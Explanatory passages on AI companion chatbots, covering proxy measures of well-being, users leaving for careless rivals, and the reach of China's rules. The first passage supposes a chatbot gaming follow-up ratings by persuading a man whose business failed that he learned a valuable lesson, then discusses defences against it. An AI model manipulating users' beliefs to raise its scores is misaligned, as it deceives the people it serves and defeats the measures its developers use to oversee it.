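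Any measure of well-being is also a proxy. A chatbot trained on three-month ratings could raise them by persuading the man whose food truck failed that he had learned a valuable lesson. Penalties for induced preference shift address part of this problem, but someone must judge which changes in people are bad. A developer can make a proxy harder to exploit by combining measures that fail in different ways, such as a rating, a record of whether the person kept the product, and a report from an independent reviewer. The developer can also keep one measure out of training and use it only to check the others. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting this way, using follow-up surveys for evaluation before training on them.

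Strict rules may also drive people to less careful providers. Suppose a careful company's chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 users a year, a new limit would halve that rate, and a careless rival's chatbot harms 5 in 1,000. The limit reduces total harm only if fewer than about 11 per cent of users leave for the rival. The threshold is lower if the people most at risk are the ones who leave, which is plausible when users are attached to a romantic companion.

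A rule that binds all providers leaves users fewer alternatives, but national laws have gaps. Latham & Watkins think China's rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model that no company supervises. China has tried to close part of this gap by making app stores check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before they list it. The check won't stop a determined user, but it prevents careless providers from reaching millions of people through the same stores as careful ones.
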